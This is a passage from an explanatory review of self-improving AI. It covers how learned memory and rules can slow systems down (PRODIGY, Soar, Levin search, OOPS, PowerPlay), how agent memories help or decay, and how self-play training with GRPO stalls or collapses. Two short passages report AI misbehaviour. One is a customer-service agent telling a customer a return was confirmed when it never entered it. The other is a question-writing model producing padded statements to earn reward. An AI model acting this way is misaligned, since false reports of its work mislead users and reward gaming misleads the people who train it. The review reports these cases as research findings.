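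Minton had PRODIGY estimate this balance for each rule while it worked, and delete those that took more time to test than they saved. Zito-Wolf (1991) reports in *Learning Search Control Knowledge*, a review of Minton's book on the project, that PRODIGY typically kept only about a fifth of the rules it generated. With those, it solved problems in block stacking, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling workshop jobs two to three times as fast as it did without learning. Hand-written rules did only slightly better. Rewriting the rules to make them quicker to test and deleting those that didn't save time overall were both critical to this result. Most of the useful rules came from failures, although Zito-Wolf suspects that this was partly due to how the program chose its examples. He also points out that when several rules help with the same decision, the program can credit the poor ones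 with some of the savings, and may then misjudge the good ones.

*Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* traces the program's success to problems whose solutions have non-recursive explanations, which are explanations that don't refer back to themselves. It also predicts that a program that only transforms the problem's definition in advance could do as well in some cases. Where that is true, PRODIGY learns nothing from solved problems that it could not get from a fresh analysis of the definition.

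Soar, a program intended to have general intelligence, had a similar difficulty. It learned only by chunking, which meant solving part of a problem and storing the result as a new rule, called a chunk. Tambe and Newell (1988), in *Some Chunks Are Expensive*, found that chunks greatly reduced the number of steps Soar needed, but that some of them made each step much slower. A program that goes from 1,000 steps of 1 millisecond each to 100 steps of 20 milliseconds each takes twice as long to finish.

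Applying a chunk can take far more work than solving the original problem did, because the chunk leaves out the guidance that made the solution easy to find. Suppose a program uses the direction of its destination on a grid to find a ten-step route almost directly. It then stores the general rule that two points are connected if a ten-step route joins them. To apply this rule without using the direction, the program may have to consider four possible moves at each of ten steps, which gives about a million routes.

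Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, proposed restricting what a chunk could express so that looking up any one chunk would take only limited effort. As a result, some general lessons no longer fit into one chunk. This remedy deals with individual rules that are slow to test. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* distinguishes this problem from the average-growth effect, where each rule is quick to test but a program has learned so many that testing them all slows it down.

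These were small programs working on simple problems, and a modern index can find one entry among millions without testing each one. An index helps much less with deciding whether an old solution still fits a new situation, which is what PRODIGY's tests were for. In Sunehag's terms, the work of finding and checking a memory is part of w(with), so a growing store can turn a positive Δ negative even if everything in it is correct.

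### Levin search, which starts afresh

PRODIGY tested memories to determine which were worth keeping. Theorists have instead looked for methods with a guarantee. The natural starting point is a method with no memory, which the mathematician Leonid Levin published in 1973. It works on any problem for which a computer can check a proposed answer.

Levin search tries out programs to find one that solves a given problem. Each program q has a probability P(q), set before the search starts, for how promising it looks. A common choice is to halve the probability for each extra bit of length, so that a program of 20 bits gets 2^−20, or about one in a million. The search sets a time limit T and runs each program for less than P(q) × T steps, including the time to check its answer. If no program solves the problem, the search doubles T and starts again.

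Each round of the method reruns every program from the round before. If each round is twice the size of the one before, the whole process takes only about twice as long as going straight to the final round. Jürgen Schmidhuber points out in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* that about half the total time always goes into the final round. For example, rounds of 1, 2, 4 and 8 units add up to 15, of which the last accounts for 8.

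If the best program for a problem, p, finds an answer and passes the check in t steps, Levin search is guaranteed to succeed within a small multiple of t/P(p) steps, even though p is unknown beforehand. The factor 1/P(p) doesn't depend on the problem's size, so if the best program's running time grows with the square of that size, Levin search's running time does too. Theorists call Levin search optimal in this sense.

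The factor may still be too large for the search to be useful. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps takes about a billion steps to find, which a computer can do in seconds or minutes. A 100-bit program, about as long as twelve letters of text, takes about 10^33 steps to find if it runs for the same time. A machine that performed a billion billion steps per second would need 40 million years. Schmidhuber remarks that constants beyond 2^500 don't make sense within this universe. A later method by Marcus Hutter reduces the factor to less than 5, but it also has to search for proofs that its programs are correct and fast. The proof search adds a delay that doesn't depend on the size of the problem and may be just as impractical.

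Levin search starts each new problem from scratch. Reusing past solutions can reduce only the constant factor in its running time. Its theoretical guarantee doesn't account for that factor, but in practice the factor determines whether the search finishes.

### The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, which divides its time

An obvious way to give Levin search a memory is to raise the probability of any program that has worked. Schmidhuber and his colleagues tried this in the 1990s, and it solved some problems that other learning methods had failed to solve. But probabilities have to add up to one, so raising some of them lowers the rest. If the next problem needs a very different program, the experience slows the search, and there is no limit to how much.

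The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS), which Schmidhuber introduced in 2002, limits the damage. It works through a series of problems in a fixed order and permanently stores each program that succeeds, in a form that later programs can run or can copy and edit. For each new problem, it spends half its time on programs that extend the most recent successful program and half on programs that start afresh but can still use anything in the store.

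If the goal is one program that solves every problem so far, a program written from scratch must be tested on all of them, while one that extends the old program needs testing only on the new problem. The added instructions run only when the old program runs out of its own. On the earlier problems it finishes before that happens, so the additions cannot change those answers.

Schmidhuber guarantees that OOPS solves the current problem within about 8t/P(p) steps, where p is any program that solves it in t steps. The factor of 8 arises because dividing the time, doubling the time limit and undoing the changes made by failed programs each double the number of steps. He expects the overhead of real computers to raise the factor to below 100. However, stored programs can make P(p) much larger. If a solution would take 40 bits to write from scratch but only 20 bits as a call to an old program with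 a small change, its probability is about a million times as high, which far outweighs a factor of 8 or even 100. If the store contains nothing useful, OOPS loses little time, whereas PRODIGY had no such limit on how much its unfiltered rules could slow it down.

OOPS has its own version of the utility problem, though. The more programs it stores, the harder it is to pick out the useful one. Naming one program among 1,000 equally likely ones takes about ten bits, which makes any solution that relies on it about a thousand times less probable. Schmidhuber therefore expects OOPS to spend much of its learning on how to find and adapt its earlier programs.

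He tested the method on 60 problems. The first 30 asked for a program that writes a number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s, up to 30 of each. The rest were Towers of Hanoi puzzles, in which the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The 30-disk puzzle takes more than a billion moves. When OOPS began with the puzzles, it got no further than three disks in a week. It did better when it began with the 1s and 2s, solving those in about a third of a day and finding a program that solves the puzzle for any number of disks within about three more days.

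Both halves of the search were useful. On the first five problems, OOPS kept adding to its old program, which produced long, clumsy code. On the sixth, a fresh start produced a short program that also solved the remaining 24, in about 20 milliseconds. The earlier solutions didn't help OOPS find this short program, but the short program did help it find the program for the puzzles. The puzzle program never ran the short program, but began by making its instructions more likely to come up in the rest of the search. Schmidhuber calculates that this made the search about 1,000 times as fast, and that it would otherwise have taken several years.

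The example is favourable because Schmidhuber chose the order of the problems and raised the probabilities of some helpful instructions by hand. OOPS doesn't invent easier problems to practise on, and he acknowledges that a badly chosen series can take longer than the final problem alone. The constant factor also remains. He estimates that a version of OOPS with the mass of the sun, computing as fast as physics allows, might take a minute to find an additional 200 bits of a program that runs for 10^20 steps, but that programs of this kind with 300 additional bits would remain out of reach for centuries. Yampolskiy counts Levin search and OOPS among the brute-force approaches to self-improvement, along with the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. He considers this approach optimal in theory but infeasible in practice.

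These figures assume that most programs of the same length look about equally promising. The factor 1/P(p) is small for a searcher with good expectations. If a trained language model writes a correct 100-bit program on one attempt in ten, then P(p) is a tenth rather than 2^−100, and a few dozen attempts will very probably be enough. Those expectations come from a great deal of earlier work during training, so the model benefits from that work without looking up a stored solution. Obtaining such a P is most of the practical difficulty, and the guarantees do not provide a way to do it.

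### PowerPlay, which must not forget

OOPS needs someone to supply its problems. *POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) describes a system that invents its own. PowerPlay searches for a new task together with a change to its problem solver. It accepts the first pair it finds where the old solver cannot do the new task, but the changed solver can do both that task and every task accepted before. It then searches for another pair.

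PowerPlay counts doing an old task with less time or storage as a new task. It will therefore return to problems it has already solved whenever a speedup is easier to find than a task of a new kind. The designer can prevent an endless series of tiny gains by requiring each speedup to exceed some minimum. Even large speedups on old tasks may not make the system better at improving itself.

Enforcing the ban on forgetting can take a lot of computation. If PowerPlay retests every accepted task after each change, it will have run about 500,000 tests by the time it has accepted 1,000 tasks, not counting tests of rejected changes. Schmidhuber suggests recording which parts of the solver each task uses. If a change affects parts that only five old tasks rely on, PowerPlay needs to retest only those five. It could also add new parts without changing the old ones, and then the old tasks would need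 no retesting. Because PowerPlay takes the first pair that passes, and pairs with little to retest pass sooner, it tends to find changes that leave most of its earlier skills untouched. Schmidhuber reports that a neural network trained this way divided itself into partly separate modules.

If PowerPlay added separate code for every task, it would run out of storage and then have to use the same code for several tasks. Schmidhuber expects it to become harder to find new tasks that PowerPlay can learn without disrupting its solutions to old ones, much as people learn few completely new skills after early childhood.

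A second version of PowerPlay may forget if that lowers its total costs. One formula he suggests for the cost is

length of the solver + α × (time on all accepted tasks − rewards for solving them),

where α sets the price of time relative to storage. With α = 1, deleting a 500-bit shortcut that saved 300 steps on an old task lowers the cost by 200, so PowerPlay would count the deletion as progress. This is close to Sunehag's rule for keeping a resource, except that PowerPlay adds up the costs of the tasks it has already accepted, while Sunehag's rule looks at the tasks still to come. The two can disagree. PowerPlay might hold on to a shortcut for a task that will never come up again.

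PowerPlay's strict version guarantees that it will not lose a skill, but not how soon it will learn the next one. Schmidhuber designed it for practical use because most real problems are so small that the universal methods' constant slowdown can outweigh everything else. But PowerPlay also has to search for programs, and if it uses the method of OOPS for this, the factor 1/P(p) applies again. The program it needs must invent a task, change the solver and show that no old skill has been lost, which makes it longer and less probable than a program that only solves a problem. Choosing the easiest available task keeps this factor down, but PowerPlay may then spend its time on easy tasks and put off hard ones that would have taught it more. Schmidhuber warns that the skills it has taught itself will not help with some problems that people want solved, and may even slow down the search.

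## What do today's AI agents remember from one task to the next?

Unlike the strict version of PowerPlay, which never loses a skill, a language model with frozen weights keeps nothing from a session after it ends. If it spends an afternoon working out how a company's billing software behaves, it will have to work it out again the next morning, unless something outside the model has kept a record.

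In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe two ways a system can do better after training. It can use more computation on a task, for example by trying several answers, which usually leaves nothing behind when the task ends. Or it can change something that lasts, such as the weights or a store of text outside the model. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) prefer text because changing it generally takes fewer resources than changing weights, and because people can read it and delete errors.

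### What a scaffold can keep

The simplest memory is a file of notes. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had one agent run about 100 experiments on the design of an image-recognition network over ten weeks. For each experiment, the agent logged why it was trying a change, what it changed and what happened. Partway through, the researchers required it to read the whole log at the start of every session.

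A scaffold can also keep transcripts of earlier attempts and search them for tasks like the current one. Or it can keep a library of skills, which are programs or instructions that worked before. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft, stores its skills as code and reuses them.

Agents also need memory within a single session when a task is long. When the text gets too long for the context window, the scaffold has the model summarise the older part and continue from the summary. Coding agents depend on this less, because the unfinished program is saved in files. *MemGym* (2026) found that an added memory made little difference on coding tasks but clearly helped with dialogue and web browsing.

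### One memory, from writing to use

In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) built a memory for agents that use websites or repair software. One task was to buy a well-reviewed, inexpensive product from the men's shoe category of an online shop. Without a memory, the agent took 29 steps because it struggled to find the filter for men's products. With a stored hint about filtering by category, it took 10 steps.

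ReasoningBank writes its memories when a task ends. A language model reads the transcript and judges whether the agent succeeded, without seeing the right answer. It then extracts up to three lessons, which are strategies to repeat if the agent succeeded or mistakes to avoid if it failed. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice, and should be general enough to use on other tasks.

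The scaffold adds the lessons to a file, along with the transcript, the wording of the task and an embedding of the task, which is a list of numbers that is similar for tasks with similar meanings. It never merges or deletes anything. When a new task arrives, the scaffold computes its embedding, finds the most similar earlier task and copies that task's lessons into the agent's instructions. The instructions also tell the agent to discuss, before each action, whether to use each lesson.

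In another case, a customer asked for the date of her first purchase. The agent without a memory looked only at the table of recent orders and gave the wrong date. The agent with ReasoningBank had a lesson about checking the full history and found the earliest order.

### How a memory can do harm

Errors can occur at every stage of this cycle. On shopping tasks, the model that judged the attempts was right only 72.7% of the time. Its mistakes did little damage. When Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges that were right 70% to 90% of the time, the agent's success rate hardly changed.

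Performance was more sensitive to how much the agent retrieved. The agent succeeded on 39.0% of shopping tasks without a memory and 49.7% with the lessons from one earlier task, but its success rate fell to 46.0% with lessons from two tasks and 44.4% with lessons from four. PRODIGY's extra rules slowed it down because it had to test each one. A language model can read a few extra lessons with almost no delay, but they may contradict each other or be irrelevant to the task.

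A memory can also be out of date. An assistant told that a user has moved from Berlin to Lisbon might correctly say, if asked, that her Berlin address is no longer valid, yet still suggest a dentist in Berlin. *STALE* (2026) tested models on 400 conflicts between old memories and new information. Models that recognised a memory was outdated did not always act on the new information, and models often went along with questions based on the old fact. Agents can also fail to use memories that are correct and current. In a pilot study for *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents had the right fact in their context but failed to act on it about half the time.

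Summaries lose details, sometimes nearly all of them at once. Zhang, Hu and colleagues followed an agent that rewrote its whole memory after every task in AppWorld, a set of everyday jobs in simulated apps such as email. After 60 rewrites, the memory held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no memory.

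Smaller losses can add up to the same result. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, picked 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without a memory. Each puzzle requires inferring a rule from examples of coloured grids. The researchers gave the model the correct solutions one at a time and had it update its lessons after each. After ten rounds, GPT-5.4 could solve only ten of the 19 puzzles. It still solved all 19 when it wrote its lessons from all the puzzles at once, so the repeated rewriting caused the failures. The model had lumped unrelated puzzles together and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied.

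Stronger models delayed the decline but did not escape it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues also let coding agents manage their own memories over 400 steps:

| Model | Accuracy without memory | Highest accuracy with memory | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

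Only Claude Sonnet 5 ended up performing better than it had without a memory. This pattern is worrying for an AI that is supposed to improve over many generations, because a short test would have shown the initial rise in performance but not the later fall.

One remedy is to keep the original records and rewrite them rarely or never. Agents that had old transcripts in their context did about as well as those with distilled lessons, and their performance held up better as the memory grew. But transcripts keep accumulating, so at some point an agent has to compress or search them. *MemoryTax* (2026) suggests that strong models can do the searching. On questions about one long conversation, a memory system called Mem0 beat giving the model the full text only when the model was GPT-4o-mini, from 2024. Building that memory alone cost more than the entire run with the full text. This is weak evidence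 at most, because the test used only one conversation.

### With and without a memory

Ouyang and colleagues tested ReasoningBank on the 684 tasks of WebArena, where agents do chores on shopping, forum and software-development sites. With ReasoningBank, Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate rose from 40.5% to 48.8%, and its average number of steps per task fell from 9.7 to 8.3. The success rates of two other models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rose by 7.2 and 4.6 percentage points. On a set of 500 software bugs, Flash fixed 38.8%, up from 34.2%.

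The agent used 3% fewer tokens to act, but judging the attempts and writing the lessons used more tokens than this saved, so total use rose by 4.3%. Because more tasks succeeded, tokens per success still fell by about 13%. By Sunehag's accounting, the memory therefore had a small net benefit here.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues got larger gains with a system called ACE. It keeps its memory as a list of separate items and makes small additions and corrections, which ordinary code merges into the list, so no single rewrite can erase the whole memory. ACE raised the average score of the model DeepSeek-V3.1 on AppWorld from 42.4% to 59.5%. It did this without being given the right answers, by learning from signals such as whether its code ran.

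ACE did worse when it lacked such signals. In one financial task, labeling figures in company reports, a wrong label produces no error message. When ACE had no correct answers to learn from, accuracy dropped from 70.7% to 67.3%. A self-improving AI would face the same difficulty with any part of its design that is hard to test.

*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Recuris that separates two kinds of memory, a library of skills from earlier tasks and a checklist of what the agent still has to do in the current one. An item counts as done only when the result of an action confirms it, regardless of what the agent says. The paper reports tests of different combinations of the two on 114 customer-service tasks for an online shop, with four attempts at each.

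| Memory | Success rate | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 116,000 |
| Skills only | 60.1% | not given |
| Checklist only | 82.0% | 102,000 |
| All skills in view all the time | 65.6% | 147,000 |
| Checklist, with each skill supplied when needed | 83.6% | 101,000 |

The skills alone brought a gain of two points, which could easily be chance. Most of the improvement came from the checklist. When the agents failed, they had usually found out what the customer needed but didn't do it. In one case an agent agreed to return two skateboards and a smart watch, told the customer that everything was confirmed, and never entered the return. Without Recuris, the agent made no change in 42% of the conversations that required one, compared with 16% with Recuris.

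The checklist starts empty with each customer, so its contents are not a memory of earlier tasks. The rules for keeping it carry over, and after failures Recuris can revise those rules, the skills, and the rules for when to supply the skills. Yu and colleagues built this memory from the mistakes of one mid-sized model and gave it unchanged to stronger ones. With it, the success rate of Claude Opus 5 rose from 72.4% to 87.9%, and that of GPT-5.6 Sol from 58.3% to 76.1%. So strong models can still benefit from a designed memory, at least when it helps them finish a task, whereas the conversation test in *MemoryTax* measured only whether they could find a fact.

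Improvement that seems to come from an agent's memory can come from letting it try again. On 87 command-line tasks, an agent with one attempt and no memory solved 30. With up to four attempts and a fixed memory, it solved 51. When Recuris wrote new lessons after each failure, the agent solved 53, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Retrying with a fixed memory therefore accounted for 21 of the 23 extra tasks.

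### How often agents repeat themselves

Most memory experiments measure success, which is a poor guide to how much work an agent repeats. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) counted repetition directly. They call an action a loop if the agent repeats an earlier request with the same details and gets exactly the same result. Checking an inbox twice does not count if a new message has arrived in between. A program can detect loops without judging what the agent was trying to do.

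In one test, a small model, Qwen3-8B, worked on programming puzzles that require many requests. When it could see its full history, it looped in 29.0% of runs. When the scaffold summarised the history every time it passed 4,096 tokens, the share rose to 57.3%. Runs with a loop contained 6.5 repeated requests on average.

To find out why, the researchers reconstructed 300 moments at which the model was about to act. They made two versions of each, one with the record of the model's latest request and one without, and sampled the next action eight times from each version. The model repeated the request in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it, which shows that losing the record causes repetition.

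But keeping the record is not enough to prevent repetition. In a quarter of the runs with summaries, the model repeated word for word a request that was still in its context. Adding a list of past actions to the summaries hardly helped, as 52.0% to 62.7% of runs still had loops. When the scaffold refused repeated requests and returned the earlier result, the model still proposed them just as often.

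Further training on examples of its own loops cut the share of the model's runs with loops to 6.1% and its average number of steps from 15 to fewer than five. Its success rate on the puzzles rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%, so most of the steps had evidently been useless to this model. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, improved more, with its success rate rising from 37.7% to 44.8%.

Runs with loops are also more likely to fail. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, failed 48% of its runs with loops and 12% of those without. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) likewise found that agents that repeated an action several times in a row tended to fail. This may be partly because agents repeat themselves when they are already stuck, in which case preventing the repetition will not help.

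Other studies use a language model to judge which requests were unnecessary, and their figures depend heavily on the definition. *MEMTRACK* (2025) judged about 20% of requests redundant. In one run, an agent based on GPT-5 opened the same support ticket in its 8th request and again in its 25th. An agent with an added memory service read the same file twice. *CARE-PO* (2026) also counted requests that the agent could have combined with a neighbouring one, and judged 61.0% of a small model's requests removable. Both figures are shares of requests, so they are not comparable with the 57.3% above, which is a share of runs.

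A count also needs a rule for which repetitions are wasteful. *LAMB* (2026) distinguishes retrying a failure without fixing its cause, such as trying a locked door again without getting the key, from redoing something that worked, such as opening a door that is already open. *LAMB* judges both by what the agent could have known beforehand, so exploring a room that turns out to be empty is not redundant.

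Rediscovery over weeks is harder to measure. Safdar and Saadeldin manually reviewed their agent's log and found several well-established results that it had worked out for itself. In the first phase, the agent had no access to the research literature and could not have learned about other people's experiments from its own log. But it may well have learned some of those results in training, so the apparent rediscovery could be partly recall.

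### Does remembering make an agent better at improving?

*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) comes closest to the situation of a self-improving AI, because its agents trained other language models. The newsletter Turing Post reports that the agents did 5,111 training runs. The trained models' scores on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, rose from 22.0% to 41.4% on average, and to 62.8% when the agents could also draw on stored experience.

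That is a large gain on a task that matters for self-improvement. But the agents used their experience to carry out their plans better, and almost never to change them. They picked a training method before they had any results and tried a different one in only about 2% of cases, and extra computation did not change this. Telling an agent once to switch methods partway through produced better results than letting it continue on the same budget. An agent like this could remember every failed run and keep failing in the same way, because its notes help it tune a method it should abandon.

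Recuris revised its memory over several rounds, so its results show whether the improvements built on each other. On 86 tasks not used in the revisions, the starting version succeeded 54.1% of the time. In the most successful series, the next two versions reached 64.5% and 71.5%, but the last fell back to 63.4%. Another series stopped improving after its second round. Better memories made the agent better at serving customers, but they could not improve the program that diagnosed the failures and wrote the revisions, because that program stayed the same throughout.

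*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) has agents revise the method for building a memory. The resulting methods reached higher accuracy than ACE on the training tasks, with 4.8 times fewer practice attempts and in 13.6 times less time. This is progress in how to improve, although people designed ACE. Recursive gain in Sunehag's sense would require the agents to use their improved method to find the next one with less work, which the comparison with ACE doesn't test.

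## Can a model learn anything from problems it already solves?

An agent's notes can save it work, but only training can improve the model itself. Whether training on a solved problem changes the weights depends mainly on how reliably the model solves it. A model can still learn a lot from a problem it solves in two of eight attempts, but under the most common training method it learns nothing from one it solves every time.

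### Eight attempts at one problem

That method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning for tasks whose answers a program can check. The model attempts the same problem several times, often eight or sixteen, and the checker gives each attempt a score of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then compares each attempt with its group:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores.

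The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread around their average. The program adjusts the weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose two of the eight attempts succeed. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. If all eight attempts succeed, every score equals the average of 1, so every advantage is zero and the weights don't change. The same happens if all eight fail.

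Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the standard deviation also sets the strength of the update. With k successes in a group of eight, the strength is √(k(8 − k))/8, but the change in the weights also depends on how the right and wrong attempts differ.

| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure | Strength of the update |
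|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

A problem therefore gradually becomes less useful. If the model succeeds with probability p, the chance that all eight attempts get the same score is p^8 + (1 − p)^8. This is under 1% when p is 50%, 43% when p is 90%, and 92% when p is 99%. A trainer could keep sampling until the group contains both a success and a failure. According to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), this takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 attempts on average. That is 3 attempts at a success rate of 50%, about 10 at 90%, 100 at 99% and 1,000 at 99.9%.

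Bay and Yearick applied their formulas to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 maths problems that the model Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. It solved 7.2% of them every time and never solved 4.0%. But with groups of eight attempts, 44% of the problems would on average give no signal. Llama-3.1-8B dates from 2024, and a stronger model would solve many more of the problems every time, so a set that was useful for training one generation can be nearly useless for the next.

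Problems that are too hard are just as useless. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls them the dead zone, and makes many of them usable by giving the model the first part of a reference solution. The model then sometimes finishes the solution correctly, so its attempts differ. But this only works if someone has already solved the problem, so it can't help an AI working on questions that nobody has answered.

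### Dropping what the model has mastered

One response is to stop training on mastered problems. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a training run in which the model solved a growing share of the problems on every attempt, so fewer problems in each batch had any effect. The researchers changed the program to discard problems with only right or only wrong answers and keep drawing new ones until the batch was full. This raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a maths competition for American school students, from 42 to 50. The model also reached the same scores sooner, despite the extra attempts. But the discarded attempts still take computation. In a simulation with 6,000 very simple artificial problems, Bay and Yearick found that this method needed 3.5 times as many attempts.

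Researchers can also make a mastered problem difficult again. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) describes a way to do this with problems that a small model almost always solves. The researchers collected the model's rare failures, gave it the beginning of one, and had it continue from there. Since the model now had to recover from a mistake, it sometimes failed, and its attempts differed enough to learn from. It improved about as much as it did from training on problems of medium difficulty. But collecting each failure takes around 1,000 attempts if the model succeeds 99.9% of the time. The training also made the model slightly less likely to follow a correct line of reasoning it was given.

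### Models that write their own problems

As a model improves, a fixed set of problems has fewer useful ones left, so researchers have had models write new ones. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both writes and solves programming puzzles. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and an output, and the solver has to work out whichever of the three is missing. Running the program shows whether the answer is right. The model gets no reward for writing a puzzle that it always or never solves. For any other puzzle, the reward is 1 minus the model's success rate, which is 0.875 if it solves the puzzle once in eight attempts and 0.125 if it solves it seven times.

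This training raised average scores on coding and maths tests by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion weights, 10.2 points for one with 7 billion and 13.2 points for one with 14 billion. On tasks similar to the puzzles, the smallest model seemed to level off, while the other two were still improving after 200 training steps. "Zero" refers only to the number of practice problems that people supplied, as the models had already been pretrained.

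Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the outside checker as well. One copy of a model writes maths questions, and another answers each question ten times. The system treats the most common answer as correct, and trains the second copy on questions where between three and seven of the ten answers agree. Average scores on maths tests rose at first and then fell:

| Weights in the model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
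|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

The largest model improved for longest, but 5.5 of the 6.5 points it gained came in the first round. Part of the difficulty was that the majority answer can be wrong. VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling* reports that majority answers were correct 79% of the time in the first round but only 63% in the third.

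Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, continued the process for ten rounds with a 4-billion-weight model. Its measured score rose from 46.2 to 49.1 in round three, then fell to 34.6 by round ten. To find out why, they used a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to check the questions. The share that made sense fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth, when most contained contradictions, vague definitions or missing information.

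The filter made this worse, since only 27.6% of the questions that passed it in round five were valid. This is probably because a flawed question splits the vote and so looks suitably difficult. To test whether the flaws mattered, Li and colleagues trained one model on 1,273 questions, 507 of them flawed, and another on the same set with the flaws repaired. The first scored 46.5 and the second 49.9.

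The questions also became repetitive. The five most common types made up 17% of the training questions in round one and 69% in round five. R-Zero penalises repetition, but it detects it by comparing wording, so the same exercise with new names and numbers could pass as a new question.

Li and colleagues' own system, R-Quest, teaches the solver to reject flawed questions and uses a frozen copy of the original model to spot repeated ones. R-Quest prevented the collapse, but its score barely rose after the first five rounds, from a best of 51.6 to 51.9 in round ten. It also had help at the start from GPT-5.6 Sol, which labelled the examples of valid and flawed questions. A stricter check for repetition made the questions more varied but lowered the scores, perhaps because it excluded harder versions of familiar exercises. Some repetition of a problem type therefore seems useful, provided the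 problems get harder.

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, ran a much longer experiment, with 200 rounds of training on 3,323 mathematical statements to prove in Lean. For each statement the model had not yet proved, a second copy, the question writer, wrote an easier, related one. A third copy, the guide, scored the new statements for relevance and clarity. Without the guide, the question writer learned to produce long statements full of alternatives joined by "or", which were difficult enough to earn a reward but of little use for proving the original statements. When the researchers instead stopped training the question writer, the solver soon mastered the kinds of questions the writer could produce.

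With all three roles in place, the model solved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning had never solved. A curve fitted to the results levels off at 67.1% of all the problems, 7% higher than the curve for ordinary reinforcement learning. After about 200 rounds, this 7-billion-weight model had proved more of the statements than a related model with 671 billion weights could prove in four attempts each. The comparison is uneven because the small model had practised on those statements throughout, but it shows how much a model can gain from returning to the same problems when it also gets suitable exercises in between.

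Other studies differ on whether improvement stops after a few rounds. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), agents that learned to search for information reached their peak within about 50 training steps, and later rounds added little or nothing. In *MM-Zero* (2026), a model that practised on visual problems it had created was still improving after five rounds. Models therefore don't always plateau within a few rounds, but five rounds are too few to rule out a later plateau.

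Better rewards alone do not prevent a collapse. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) found that when a model trained on programming puzzles it wrote itself, removing the filter on what entered training caused an irreversible collapse under every reward design tested. Even when the problems are valid, a model can run out of things to learn from them. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) argues that once a model has learned what it can from its self-made data, further training amounts to imitating itself.

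### Solving an old problem with less work

Eight correct answers give no signal in GRPO only because they all have the same score. If the score also depends on length, the training program can favour the shorter ones, much as PowerPlay counts a faster solution to an old task as progress. *DAPO* includes a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows evenly to a full point at 20,480. If all eight attempts are right but one takes 18,432 tokens, that attempt loses half a point. Under the GRPO formula, its advantage is −2.65 and the others have +0.38, the same values as if the long attempt had been wrong. The size of the penalty makes no difference here, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which scales up even a tiny penalty.

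Adding this penalty raised the AIME score from 38 to 41, so discouraging very long answers did not reduce accuracy in that run. But the penalty was meant to deal with answers that exceeded the length limit, and the result does not show that typical answers got shorter. The final version of the program also discards every group with eight correct answers, so it can't use the penalty to solve mastered problems faster.

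The savings can be larger when a model has found an answer through a long search. A trainer can keep the successful attempt and train the model to produce something like it straight away. Niu and colleagues use the term "training-time amortization" for saving what a system learns in use and using it in a later round of training. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero did something similar in 2017. Its network suggested moves, a search through possible continuations found better ones, and training taught the network to suggest those moves immediately. The next search began with better suggestions and could find even better moves.

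For a language model, the saving follows from the earlier figures on repeated attempts. If training raises a model's success rate from one in ten to four in ten, the model needs 10 attempts instead of 44 for a 99% chance of at least one correct answer. That saves 34 attempts on each similar problem, so training that takes as much work as 3,400 attempts has saved that much work after 100 problems. Further training saves less and less. At a success rate of 99%, one attempt is enough, and training can only save work within that attempt. By then GRPO gets almost no signal from right and wrong answers, but raising the success rate further would save little work anyway.

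### Keeping old skills while learning new ones

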